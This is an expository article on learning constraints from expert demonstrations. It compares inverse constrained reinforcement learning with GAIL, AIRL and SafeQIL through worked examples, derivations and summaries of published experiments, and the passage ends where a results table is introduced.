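# Inverse constrained reinforcement learning compared with adversarial imitation: learning what to forbid from demonstrations

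## Background: imitation with a discriminator and learning under constraints

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that use recordings of an expert at work to infer what the expert avoids. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. ICRL takes the reward for the task as known and searches for prohibitions that would explain why the expert collected less reward than was available. Adversarial imitation learning starts from the same kind of recordings but without any reward. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and trains the learner until the classifier can no longer tell them apart. Modern versions of ICRL also train a network to separate expert samples from learner samples, so the two methods look much alike in code.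 However, the network's output in ICRL can only lower the value of a piece of behaviour, while in adversarial imitation it can also raise it.

### A driver on the longer road

Suppose a driver commutes every morning between the same two places. A short road takes 10 minutes and runs past a school, and a long road takes 14. The only written objective is to save time, so the reward for each trip is minus its length in minutes, yet the driver takes the long road every day. An observer who knows the objective can conclude that something outside it rules out the short road, without knowing what. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) starts from a similar case. A human driver who tries to minimise travelling time still obeys traffic rules and avoids endangering passers-by, because people interpret such instructions using unspoken constraints that a trained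 program lacks. The paper illustrates this with a cartoon of two bridges on the way to a goal, with a lion on the lower one. The simulator contains no lion, so a program that trains there takes the lower bridge, and the only evidence of danger is that the expert takes the upper one.

The driver's position is a state s, and each choice of road is an action a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run, here one commute, and the demonstrations are the expert's recorded trajectories. The task reward r(s, a) is known and has no term for the school. A Markov decision process, the usual model of sequential choice, consists of the states, the actions, the reward, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight.

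One more quantity does a great deal of work in both fields. The occupancy measure ρ_π records how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it as

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π),

which is the probability of the action in that state times the discounted number of visits to the state. (Some authors multiply by 1 − γ so that the values sum to 1.) If the driver turned onto the short road one morning in four, the occupancy at the junction, counted per trip and without discounting, would be 0.25 for the short road and 0.75 for the long one.

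The expected total of any function over a policy's trajectories is the sum of its values weighted by the occupancies. For the reward, J(π, r) = Σ ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a), and J(π, c) has the same form for a cost c. Each occupancy measure also belongs to exactly one policy, which can be recovered by dividing ρ(s, a) by the total occupancy of state s. A learner that reproduces the expert's occupancy measure therefore reproduces the expert's policy, and methods can work with whichever is more convenient.

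### Costs, budgets and multipliers

Writing the school into the problem takes two additions. A cost function c(s, a) assigns each pair a non-negative penalty, here 1 for turning onto the short road and 0 for everything else. A budget d limits the expected total. The outcome is a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that goes back to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call it the prevalent formalism for safe reinforcement learning. The problem is to

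maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ d.

A budget of zero makes the constraint hard, so the policy may never enter a state-action pair that carries a cost. A positive budget makes it soft. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy under a soft constraint may visit a pair whose cost far exceeds the budget, provided it does so rarely enough. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on mechanisms that override an agent's unsafe actions, raises the same objection to the whole framework, since a bound on an average cannot guarantee that an unsafe event never happens. Some applications need a limit that holds at every step, such as a minimum distance between cars, and engineers often enforce it with a separate safety filter. In theory, a zero budget also enforces such a limit, because non-negative costs average to zero only if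 the policy practically never incurs a positive cost. During training, however, a half-trained policy breaks rules that the final one would keep.

The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the constraint into a price. The Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J(π, r) − λ (J(π, c) − d)

has a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which is the weight on cost. The policy maximises L and the multiplier minimises it. For a fixed λ, the policy's half of the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the penalised reward r − λc. The procedure in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is typical: it alternates an upward gradient step on the policy with a downward one on λ, so that λ tends to rise while the policy exceeds its budget and to fall otherwise.

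The driver's case is small enough to follow by hand. Let the budget allow the short road on a quarter of mornings, so d = 0.25, and let λ start at 2 with a step size of 2. The short road then has a penalised return of −10 − 2 = −12, against −14 for the long one, so the best policy takes the short road every day and incurs a cost of 1 per trip. The update is

λ ← 2 + 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 3.5.

The short road still scores higher, at −13.5, and the next update raises λ to 5. The short road's score then falls to −15, so the driver switches to the long road. The cost drops to 0, and λ falls to 4.5 and then to 4, where the two roads tie. This value equals the four minutes that the short road saves, which supports Kushwaha and colleagues' interpretation of λ as the penalty for violating the constraint.

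Even in this example, the best policy within the budget has to randomise, because it takes the short road on exactly one morning in four. A learner that always picks one road will keep switching as λ oscillates around 4, where the two roads tie. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that such oscillation and overshoot cause violations during training, and they damped it by making the update to λ also depend on the current violation and how fast it changes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites the known result that constrained decision processes have no duality gap, which means that the best λ yields the same optimal value as the original constraint. This doesn't guarantee that the learned policy keeps to the budget, because at λ = 4 a driver who takes the short road every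 day scores as well on the penalised reward as one who stays within it.

With a hard constraint, however, the cost can never fall below the budget of zero, so the multiplier λ can rise but never fall. Any value above 4 keeps the driver off the short road, so someone who watches a law-abiding driver learns only that λ exceeds four minutes.

### Constraints from near-optimal behaviour

Going backward, from behaviour to constraint, requires a model of how experts choose. Perfect optimisation is too brittle an assumption, because a single careless trip would contradict it. Much of the ICRL literature borrows the maximum-entropy model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced for inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. For a process without chance in its transitions, the probability of a trajectory τ is

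P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z if τ breaks no constraint, and 0 otherwise.

Here r(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over all allowed trajectories. The parameter β measures how closely the expert pursues the reward. At β = 0 every allowed trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser.

With β = 0.5 and no constraint, the model gives the driver a 0.88 probability of taking the short road and 0.12 of taking the long one. The probability of taking the long road ten mornings in a row is then about six in ten billion. Forbidding the short road leaves only the long one and raises that probability to 1, and this increase in likelihood is the evidence for the constraint.

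In the ICRL problem, as Anwar and colleagues state it, the learner is given demonstrations from an optimal constrained policy, the budget, and the decision process without its cost function. The learner must find a cost function that, once added to the process, has an optimal policy producing the same demonstrations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) distinguishes the related problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which recovers the reward of an unconstrained expert, from inverse constraint learning, which recovers the constraint on an expert whose reward is known.

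Inferring rewards and inferring constraints both have too many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrations. A constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do is also consistent with them. Liu and colleagues show a less extreme case, in which several different forbidden regions account for the same path, but only the region that blocks a better route affects what the expert does. There is a further ambiguity when the reward is unknown, because a driver who dislikes the short road and a driver who may not use it produce the same demonstrations. Only separate information about the driver's reward can distinguish them. Assuming the reward is known is convenient but not harmless, and newer work tries to relax this assumption. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts demonstrations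 from several kinds of expert into clusters, fits reward weights to each cluster, and infers the constraints that all of them share.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the formulation that later work built on. They start from a nominal model, a decision process broader than the real one. A generic model of a car might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, a speed limit may rule out states above 100 km/h and the engine may rule out accelerations above 4 m/s². They define a constraint as a set of state-action pairs and impose it by deleting those pairs from the model. If a state loses all its actions, they also delete the actions that lead into it, and they repeat this step until there is nothing more to delete.

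Glen Chou and colleagues had already reasoned in 2018 that if a demonstrator avoids a higher-reward route, something along that route must be forbidden. This leaves many candidate constraints and no principled way to rank them, but they can be ranked by how likely they make the demonstrations. The demonstrations' rewards are fixed, so a constraint can make the demonstrations more probable only by removing other trajectories, which shrinks the normalizing constant Z. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability under the nominal model, which describes an unconstrained agent, without removing any demonstration.

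Left to range over all possible sets of pairs, this criterion leads straight back to forbidding everything unseen. Scobee and Sastry restrict the candidates to minimal constraints, each of which bans a single state, a single action or a single feature of the environment, and add them greedily:

1. Compute for each candidate the share of nominal trajectories that would touch it at least once.
2. Pick the candidate with the largest share among those that no demonstration touches.
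3. Delete it from the model and check how much closer the predicted trajectories have come to the demonstrated ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.
4. Discard the candidate and stop if the gain is below a threshold; otherwise keep it and repeat.

Finding the best combination of constraints is a maximum-coverage problem, which is NP-hard. After two rounds, greedy selection is guaranteed to cover at least 75% of the probability that the best pair of constraints would cover. After any number of rounds, it covers at least about 63% of what the best set of that size would.

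The threshold guards against inferring false constraints. Suppose the driver has a third option, a 30-minute detour along the coast. Once the short road is ruled out, the model assigns the coastal road a probability of about 0.0003. Banning it would improve the fit by almost nothing, so the procedure stops whether or not the coastal road is closed. The paper's test on a 9-by-9 grid had a similar result. Agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and were penalized for distance. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered constraints on a feature, an action and states, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading right would rarely make that move anyway. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fit looked excellent, but many of the inferred constraints were false.

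A second test used 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on a floor, which the researchers divided into one-foot squares. The researchers first learned a nominal reward from people crossing the empty floor. The algorithm then located the obstacle in the middle, though it missed some blocked squares and marked three free ones. The result is modest, but the data came from people rather than from the model's own assumptions.

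The method has limits, most of which Scobee and Sastry list. The probability formula is exact only when transitions are deterministic. The algorithm rules out any candidate constraint that even one demonstration violates. It also needs the transition probabilities and a finite list of states and actions, a requirement that Anwar and colleagues later dropped by training a neural network to judge which state-action pairs are allowed.

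### Imitation with a discriminator

When a learner has recordings of an expert but no task reward, the simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state. Small errors then carry the learner into situations missing from the recordings, where it errs more. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring whole trajectories, but many of its algorithms had to solve a full reinforcement-learning problem every time they adjusted the reward. Ho and Ermon questioned the need to learn a cost function first when the aim is a policy.

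Their theoretical answer was that running IRL, and then reinforcement learning on its output, amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The penalty that IRL places on complicated cost functions determines what "close" means. With no penalty, the match is exact, and the recovered costs are Lagrange multipliers on the equalities ρ_π(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a), one for every state-action pair, where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. These multipliers can take either sign, unlike the one in the driver's problem, which had to be non-negative because its constraint was an inequality. The costs can therefore encourage the learner to visit a state-action pair or discourage it from doing so.

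Exact matching fails on real data. A finite set of recordings leaves most pairs of a large environment with a count of zero, and a learner that had to match those zeros could never go there, "simply due to lack of data", in their words. Constraint inference runs into the same trap when it forbids everything unseen. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) softens the match by way of a game. Throughout, let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. The game is

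min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − w H(π),

where the expectations run over the expert's pairs and the learner's, H is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and w is a small weight that the authors set to zero on all but one task. The original paper labels the two classes the opposite way, so that its D is high for the learner. Replacing D by 1 − D converts one version into the other.

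For a fixed policy one can write down the best discriminator. At each pair it should maximise ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ_E / D = ρ_π / (1 − D), and hence

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)).

If the expert's occupancy of a pair is 0.3 and the learner's is 0.1, then the ideal discriminator outputs D = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. With the numbers reversed, D = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues proved the general formula in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) for a game between a generator of synthetic data and a classifier. GAIL takes its game and its name from that paper. In practice the occupancies are unknown, so the discriminator is a network fitted to finite samples, and it only approximates the formula. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) distinguishes this empirical discriminator from the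 ideal one.

Training alternates between the two players:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, raising D on the expert's pairs and lowering it on the learner's.
3. Take a reinforcement-learning step on the policy with −log(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward, using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which caps how far one step can change the policy.

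A pair with D = 0.75 gives the learner a reward of 1.39, and a pair with D = 0.25 gives 0.29, so the policy moves toward what the expert does more often. Because the reward is always positive, the learner also has an incentive to prolong an episode.

In the commute example, a learner that begins by taking the short road on 88% of mornings gets D = 0 there and D = 1 / 1.12 = 0.89 on the long road, for rewards of 0 and about 2.2. It shifts to the long road within a few rounds. The calculation doesn't include travel time or any constraint that forbids the short road.

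As the learner's occupancies approach the expert's, the two terms in the denominator become equal and D tends to 1/2. The value of the game, leaving the entropy term aside, then reaches its minimum of −log 4. The amount by which the value exceeds this minimum measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they coincide. At that point the learner has succeeded, but the discriminator gives the same reward, log 2, for the long road and for every other pair that both parties visit. A second learner trained on it from scratch would therefore get no guidance about which of those pairs matter. For pairs that neither party visits, the theory doesn't guarantee even a value of 1/2, because the proof in *Generative Adversarial Networks* leaves the discriminator undefined outside the data of both players. By the end of training neither party visits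 the short road, so the network's output there is left over from earlier rounds.

GAIL worked well as a way to obtain a policy. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations cut to about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder physics tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert at every data set size they tried, while behavioural cloning stayed at or below 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one simple reaching task, however. GAIL also saved only expert data, since it needed about as many interactions with the environment as training the expert from its true reward had taken. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) counts GAIL as the best-known work of its kind, with several later methods following the same pattern.

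### Recovering a reward that survives a change of environment

A year later, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to keep something when the discriminator goes flat. In their method, AIRL, the discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

The learner's own action probability π(a|s) is available, so only the function f in the discriminator needs training. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The expected sum of this reward over a trajectory is the expected total of f plus the policy's entropy, so the learner is doing maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as its reward. When the learner matches the expert, D is again 1/2, but now exp(f) must equal the expert's action probability. If the expert takes one action 80%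 of the time and another 20%, f is −0.22 for the first and −1.61 for the second, so f still distinguishes the two actions even though D is the same for both.

However, f has learned the expert's advantage function, which measures how much better each action is than the expert's average behavior from that state. Advantages depend on where actions lead, so they reflect both the expert's goals and the layout of the environment. The underlying ambiguity has been known since 1999, when Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that adding a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state and with s′ the next state, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Demonstrations from one environment are therefore not enough to distinguish the original reward from such a "shaped" version.

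A three-state example in the AIRL paper shows how a shaped reward can fail when the dynamics change. An agent at S can take action a, which leads to A, or action b, which leads to B, and from either it returns to S. Returning from A gives a reward of +1 and returning from B gives −1, so the agent should keep choosing a. A shaped reward that gives +1 for choosing a at S, −1 for choosing b, and nothing on the way back produces the same behaviour. If the transitions are swapped so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the agent should choose b. But the shaped reward still gives +1 for a, so an agent that follows it keeps choosing a and receives a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

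Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a true reward and a set of possible dynamics, if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every one of those dynamics. To obtain one, they split f in two:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The term g is a reward that depends only on the state, and h accounts for the shaping. At the optimum, under the right conditions, g equals the true reward and h equals the expert's value function, each up to a constant.

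The proof that AIRL recovers the true reward relies on demanding conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, transitions must be deterministic, training must reach the optimum, and the environment must be decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can reach both in one step, and if X is linked to Y and Y to Z, then X is also linked to Z. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked in this way. The three-state example is not decomposable, because S leads to both A and B, which links those two, but no state leads both to S and to one of the others. Adding an action that lets the agent stay at S would fix this. A companion theorem in the opposite direction shows that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be a function of the state alone. A penalty for being on the school road could meet this requirement, but a limit on acceleration could not,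 because it concerns actions.

The experiments support the theory where its conditions roughly hold. In random environments of 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward and stayed optimal after the researchers replaced the transition probabilities, while a version whose reward could also depend on actions did barely better than random behaviour. The researchers also trained on a simulated four-legged "ant", then shrank and disabled two of its legs. On the altered ant, a policy trained afresh on the state-only AIRL reward scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for the policy GAIL had learned on the intact ant and 315.5 for training on the true reward. When the environment didn't change, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally, but restricting AIRL's reward to states could lower its score. On the simulated half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward on states and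 actions and 891.9 with a reward on states alone.

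## First view: a feasibility network is trained like a discriminator but learns something else

AIRL obtains a reusable reward by giving the discriminator a special form. Anwar and colleagues wanted a reusable constraint. They started from Scobee and Sastry's likelihood rather than from adversarial imitation, but their network is still trained much like GAIL's discriminator. The argument that it learns something else depends on the reward being known. They point out that most tasks amount to doing one thing while avoiding certain others, and that the thing to be done is often easy to write down as a reward. GAIL's discriminator has to account for everything that distinguishes the expert from the learner, including the pursuit of the goal. If the learner already pursues the goal, whatever still distinguishes the expert should be the constraint.

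### The likelihood and its gradient

To handle continuous positions and joint torques, Anwar and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test in the maximum-entropy formula with a feasibility network ζ(s, a), whose output lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The feasibility of a trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of ζ over its steps, so one forbidden step rules out the whole trajectory. For N demonstrations τ_1, …, τ_N, the average log-likelihood is

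L = (1/N) Σ_i [β r(τ_i) + log ζ(τ_i)] − log Z, with Z = ∫ exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) dτ.

To train the network, one needs the gradient of L with respect to its weights. The reward term does not depend on the weights, so it drops out. The gradient of log Z is (1/Z) ∫ exp(β r(τ)) ∇ζ(τ) dτ, and the identity ∇ζ = ζ ∇log ζ turns this into

∫ [exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z] ∇log ζ(τ) dτ.

The bracket is the probability that the maximum-entropy model assigns to τ under the current constraint, so the integral is an average over trajectories of the constrained policy π_ζ. The result is

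∇L = E_expert[∇log ζ(τ)] − E_π_ζ[∇log ζ(τ)].

Training raises ζ along the expert's trajectories and lowers it along those of a learner that pursues the task under the current constraint. Where the two sets of trajectories agree, the increases and decreases cancel.

In the commuting example, β stays at 0.5 and ζ for the long road stays at 1, while ζ for the short road starts at 1. The model learner takes the short road on 88% of mornings and the expert never does, so the downward push on log ζ for the short road is 0.88. Once ζ has fallen to 0.1, the learner takes the short road on 42% of mornings and the push is 0.42. At ζ = 0.01, the push is about 0.07. It fades because the constraint has taken effect, and the low value stays in the network. The short road still saves four minutes, so if ζ drifted back up, the learner would take that road more often and the gradient would lower ζ again.

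The likelihood only weakly determines the overall level of ζ, however. If all episodes have the same length, halving ζ for every pair multiplies every ζ(τ) by the same factor, which cancels against Z. Anwar and colleagues add a regulariser, −δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|, summed over expert and learner trajectories, with δ between 0 and 1. They introduce it to prevent overfitting and keep the number of constraints small. It also sets the level of ζ, because it pulls ζ toward 1 wherever changing ζ doesn't affect the likelihood.

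### The training loop

The second average in the gradient requires samples from a policy that does the task well under the current ζ. Training therefore alternates between the policy and the network:

1. Train the policy on the task reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to hold the expected cost 1 − ζ within a budget. The update rule is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which, like TRPO, limits how far one step can change the policy.
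2. Sample trajectories from this policy.
3. Update ζ along the gradient above, with the regulariser added.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times, but stop early if the new ζ implies a policy too different from the one that produced the samples.
5. Return to step 1.

Step 1 is slow, which is why each policy serves for several updates of ζ. By the second update, though, the samples come from a policy that fits an older version of the network. Anwar and colleagues correct for this by giving each learner sample the importance weight

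ω(s, a) = ζ_new(s, a) / ζ_old(s, a).

If ζ for the short road has dropped from 0.8 to 0.2 since the last policy step, each sampled trip along it gets a weight of one quarter. The exact correction would multiply these ratios over the whole trajectory and divide by the factor by which Z has changed. The single-step ratio is less noisy, but using it means assuming that Z has hardly changed and treating the steps of a trajectory as independent.

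These assumptions fail if ζ moves too far, and early stopping is meant to prevent that. The rule uses upper bounds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, in both directions, with thresholds of 10 and 2.5. One bound is wrong as printed. It is given as 2 log ω̄, where ω̄ is the average weight of a whole trajectory. This is negative whenever ω̄ is below 1, but a KL divergence cannot be negative. The exact value, log ω̄ minus the average of log ω(τ), could be computed from the same samples. The bound in the other direction is sound, so the rule still limits how far ζ moves.

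Two settings also depart from the theory. The first is the entropy bonus in the policy step. It should have weight 1/β, which makes the policy match the maximum-entropy model, but the published settings use 0 in every experiment, so the learner samples come from a policy trained purely to maximise reward within the constraint. The second is the constraint budget. The network's output never quite reaches 1, so no policy can meet a budget of exactly 0. Anwar and colleagues note this and call for a very small positive budget, but the published settings list 0. λ can then only rise, though it rises slowly as long as ζ is close to 1 along the expert's route.

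### The same samples, three losses

Anwar and colleagues built two baselines to test whether the full method is necessary. The first, a binary classifier, keeps the constrained policy step but trains ζ with ordinary cross-entropy to distinguish expert from learner samples. The second, GAIL-Constraint, uses ζ as a GAIL discriminator and drops the budget and the multiplier, so the learner maximises r + log ζ.

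| | ICRL | Binary classifier | GAIL-Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised on expert samples | log ζ | log ζ | log ζ |
| Maximised on learner samples | −log ζ, weighted by ω | log(1 − ζ) | log(1 − ζ) |
| Regulariser | pulls ζ toward 1 | none described | none described |
| Learner's problem | r, with a budget on 1 − ζ | r, with a budget on 1 − ζ | r + log ζ |
| Weight on the learned term | λ, adjusted in training | λ, adjusted in training | fixed at 1 |

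The expert's line is the same in all three columns. GAIL-Constraint also satisfies the forbid-only restriction, because log ζ is never positive. In the original GAIL, the learned term is always a bonus, because Ho and Ermon's regulariser allows only costs that are negative everywhere. A pair with D = 0.75 receives a bonus of 1.39 in the original GAIL but a penalty of 0.29 in GAIL-Constraint. The sign of the learned term therefore does not distinguish ICRL from GAIL-Constraint, its closest rival, so the two must differ in the learner's line of the loss and in how the policy uses ζ.

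The consequences of that line are easy to work out for a single state-action pair. (The derivation that follows is the author's own and does not appear in Anwar and colleagues' paper.) Suppose ζ can take any value at each pair independently, and let u be the number that the network passes through its final sigmoid to produce ζ. The derivative of log ζ with respect to u is 1 − ζ, and that of log(1 − ζ) is −ζ. With ρ_E and ρ_π for how often the expert and the learner visit the pair, the net push on u is

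- ICRL, before weighting: (ρ_E − ρ_π)(1 − ζ)
- cross-entropy: ρ_E (1 − ζ) − ρ_π ζ

Training with cross-entropy converges to ζ = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), the formula for the ideal discriminator. ζ is 1/2 for state-action pairs that the expert and learner visit equally often, and 0 for pairs that only the learner visits, even if they are harmless. Because an untrained learner moves roughly at random and visits many pairs the expert never needed, a classifier tends to forbid everything the expert did not visit. Anwar and colleagues diagnosed the same problem in both baselines in their transfer experiments.

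When the learner and the expert visit a pair equally often, the ICRL push on ζ is zero at any value of ζ, and the regulariser can take ζ all the way to 1. A pair that a good learner shares with the expert therefore ends up fully allowed, whereas a classifier can't do this without more expert visits than learner visits. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) reports a related conflict in its own loss. At pairs that both the learner and the expert visited, one term raised the cost while another lowered it, which slowed learning. Giving less weight to learner trajectories that resembled the expert's helped a little.

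ICRL needs its importance weights when the expert and the learner visit a pair at different rates. If ρ_E = 0.3 and ρ_π = 0.4, a discriminator trained with cross-entropy settles at 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. The unweighted ICRL push is negative at every ζ, so with a frozen learner it would drive ζ to 0 even though the expert visits the pair regularly. With the weights, the push becomes (ρ_E − ω ρ_π)(1 − ζ), which vanishes when ω = ρ_E / ρ_π. ζ then stays at three quarters of its previous value until the next policy step.

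On pairs that only the learner visits, however, ICRL eventually reaches the same result as the classifier. The push is −ω ρ_π (1 − ζ), and a regulariser with δ below 1 weakens it without reversing it, at least if the regulariser acts on single pairs and is averaged over samples like the other terms. ICRL does take longer. At ζ = 0.95, the unweighted push on a learner-only pair is 0.05 ρ_π, compared with 0.95 ρ_π for cross-entropy. This leaves more time for the policy to move away from a pair for other reasons, such as a low reward. But the loss has no equivalent of Scobee and Sastry's threshold, which kept the coastal road from being forbidden. If the learner kept trying that road occasionally, ICRL would eventually forbid it.

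The derivation also suggests why the binary classifier might do worse than GAIL-Constraint, although both use the same loss. Suppose the learner matches the expert perfectly over an episode of 1,000 steps, so that ζ is 1/2 at every step. In GAIL-Constraint, the penalty is then log(1/2) = −0.69 at every step, and this constant doesn't affect which shared actions are best. With the binary classifier, the same ζ gives a cost of 1/2 at every step, which exceeds the budget of zero. The multiplier therefore keeps rising, and eventually only the classifier's cost, not the task reward, shapes the policy.

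### Results where the constraint was learned

The first test environment, LapGridWorld, is a rectangular track on an 11-by-11 grid, where moving onto a tile with a golden dollar earns a reward of 3. The intended behaviour is to drive clockwise around the track. A learner trained only on the reward instead steps back and forth at one dollar tile, which earns more than driving around the track. The expert data consist of a single run of 200 steps.

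The other two tests use simulated robots. HalfCheetah has 18 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, and the four-legged Ant has 113 and 8. Anwar and colleagues changed the standard rewards to count distance in either direction. Moving backward is easier for both robots, so a learner without constraints tends to go that way. The hidden constraint forbids every position with x below −3. HalfCheetah had 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and Ant had 45 of 500 steps each.

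Anwar and colleagues measured reward in a version of each environment that ends the episode at the first violation, and counted violations per step in the unconstrained simulator. They used 5 random seeds for LapGridWorld and 10 for each robot. ICRL and GAIL-Constraint both reached the expert's level on all three tasks, and the binary classifier did much worse.

These results show that a feasibility network can learn from high-dimensional demonstrations without a model of the dynamics, which earlier methods could not do. They do not show an advantage for ICRL over a discriminator with a known reward. The constraints may be too simple to distinguish the two. In the robot tasks, the forbidden region is everything behind a single line, and the expert runs the other way. Any function that lowers the value of running backward will reproduce the expert, whether it penalizes only the positions behind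 the line at −3 or every position the expert happened not to visit.

Anwar and colleagues ablated only part of the method. On HalfCheetah, with 5 seeds, they switched off importance sampling, early stopping or both, and varied the number of network updates per policy step. They concluded from the training curves that both components matter. They did not remove the regulariser, which by the derivation above separates "allowed" from "equally common in both data sets". The binary classifier comes closest to an ablation of the loss, since it keeps the policy step, and its poor results count in favour of the likelihood gradient.

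An independent rerun was less favourable to ICRL. Gaurav and colleagues repeated the robot experiments with the line moved from −3 to −1, which they considered harder, and measured the mean squared error between the learned and true constraints over an even grid of positions from −5 to 5. ICRL's error was 0.41 on Ant and 0.35 on HalfCheetah, while GAIL-Constraint's was 0.17 and 0.20. Forbidding nothing would have given an error of about 0.40, so on Ant the feasibility network was no better than having no constraint. ICRL had the lower error on two small gridworlds, at 0.11 and 0.21 compared with 0.31 and 0.25 for GAIL-Constraint.

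Gaurav and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and they acknowledge that ICRL may need separate tuning for each constraint. On HalfCheetah, ICRL's visits also matched the expert's better than GAIL-Constraint's did, even though ICRL's learned constraint had the larger error. Matching the expert's behaviour does not show that a method has recovered the expert's constraint, which is what the first view requires.

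### SafeQIL: a discriminator without a claim to constraints

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, keep the discriminator and the known reward but no longer try to recover the constraint. They motivate their method, SafeQIL, with an objection to the product ζ(τ). They read the cost of a trajectory as 1 minus this product, so a single step with a low ζ can give the whole trajectory a high cost. Values only slightly below 1 also compound over many steps. If ζ is 0.99 at each of 100 steps, the product is 0.37 and the cost is 0.63. This gives the learner little incentive to recover after a bad step. They also identify the opposite problem, that a large enough reward makes a trajectory look promising even though the network is uncertain about several of its steps.

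SafeQIL therefore works with the value of single steps. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total reward a policy can expect after taking action a in state s. SafeQIL aims to maximise the sum of Q over all demonstrated state-action pairs, provided that actions in states outside the demonstrations do not, in expectation, have higher Q-values than the demonstrated ones. A discriminator φ(s) estimates the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrated distribution. It is trained to distinguish demonstrated states from the learner's stored states, using a cross-entropy loss plus a penalty that keeps its gradients moderate.

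The reward that enters Q is a blend:

R = φ(s) r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) log φ(s).

For a task reward of 1, the blended reward is 0.89 at φ = 0.9, 0.15 at φ = 0.5 and −1.97 at φ = 0.1. With non-negative task rewards, which Papadopoulos and Vouros assume, the discriminator can only lower the reward, so the blend is another case of the forbid-only restriction. φ does not depend on the action, but an action that leads from an unfamiliar state back to a familiar one still earns a higher Q-value, so the learner can learn to recover.

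The rest of the method modifies soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns a policy together with its Q-values. For each stored learner state, SafeQIL looks up a similar demonstrated state and uses its Q-value as a ceiling. (The printed formula minimises cosine similarity, which taken literally would select the least similar state.) The training loss for Q then has these parts:

- On learner samples, with weight φ, the usual SAC error for the task reward.
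- On learner samples, with weight 1 − φ, the error for the penalty log φ, plus the squared amount by which Q exceeds the ceiling.
- On demonstrated samples, at full weight, the error for the task reward, which anchors Q to what the expert actually earned.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robots with known safety costs. In Goal, a point robot navigates among obstacles, and in Circle, its only constraints are boundaries. In Button and Push, a car has to interact with objects. They recorded 40 demonstrations per task by steering the robots from a keyboard, all with zero safety cost. They trained each method with 3 seeds and evaluated it over 40 episodes.

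One comparison method, VICRL, is a variant of ICRL that learns a probability distribution over constraints. SAC-GAIL imitates using only the discriminator's reward. ICRL appears twice, once with its own best settings (A) and once with VICRL's (B). Each cell gives mean reward, then mean safety cost.

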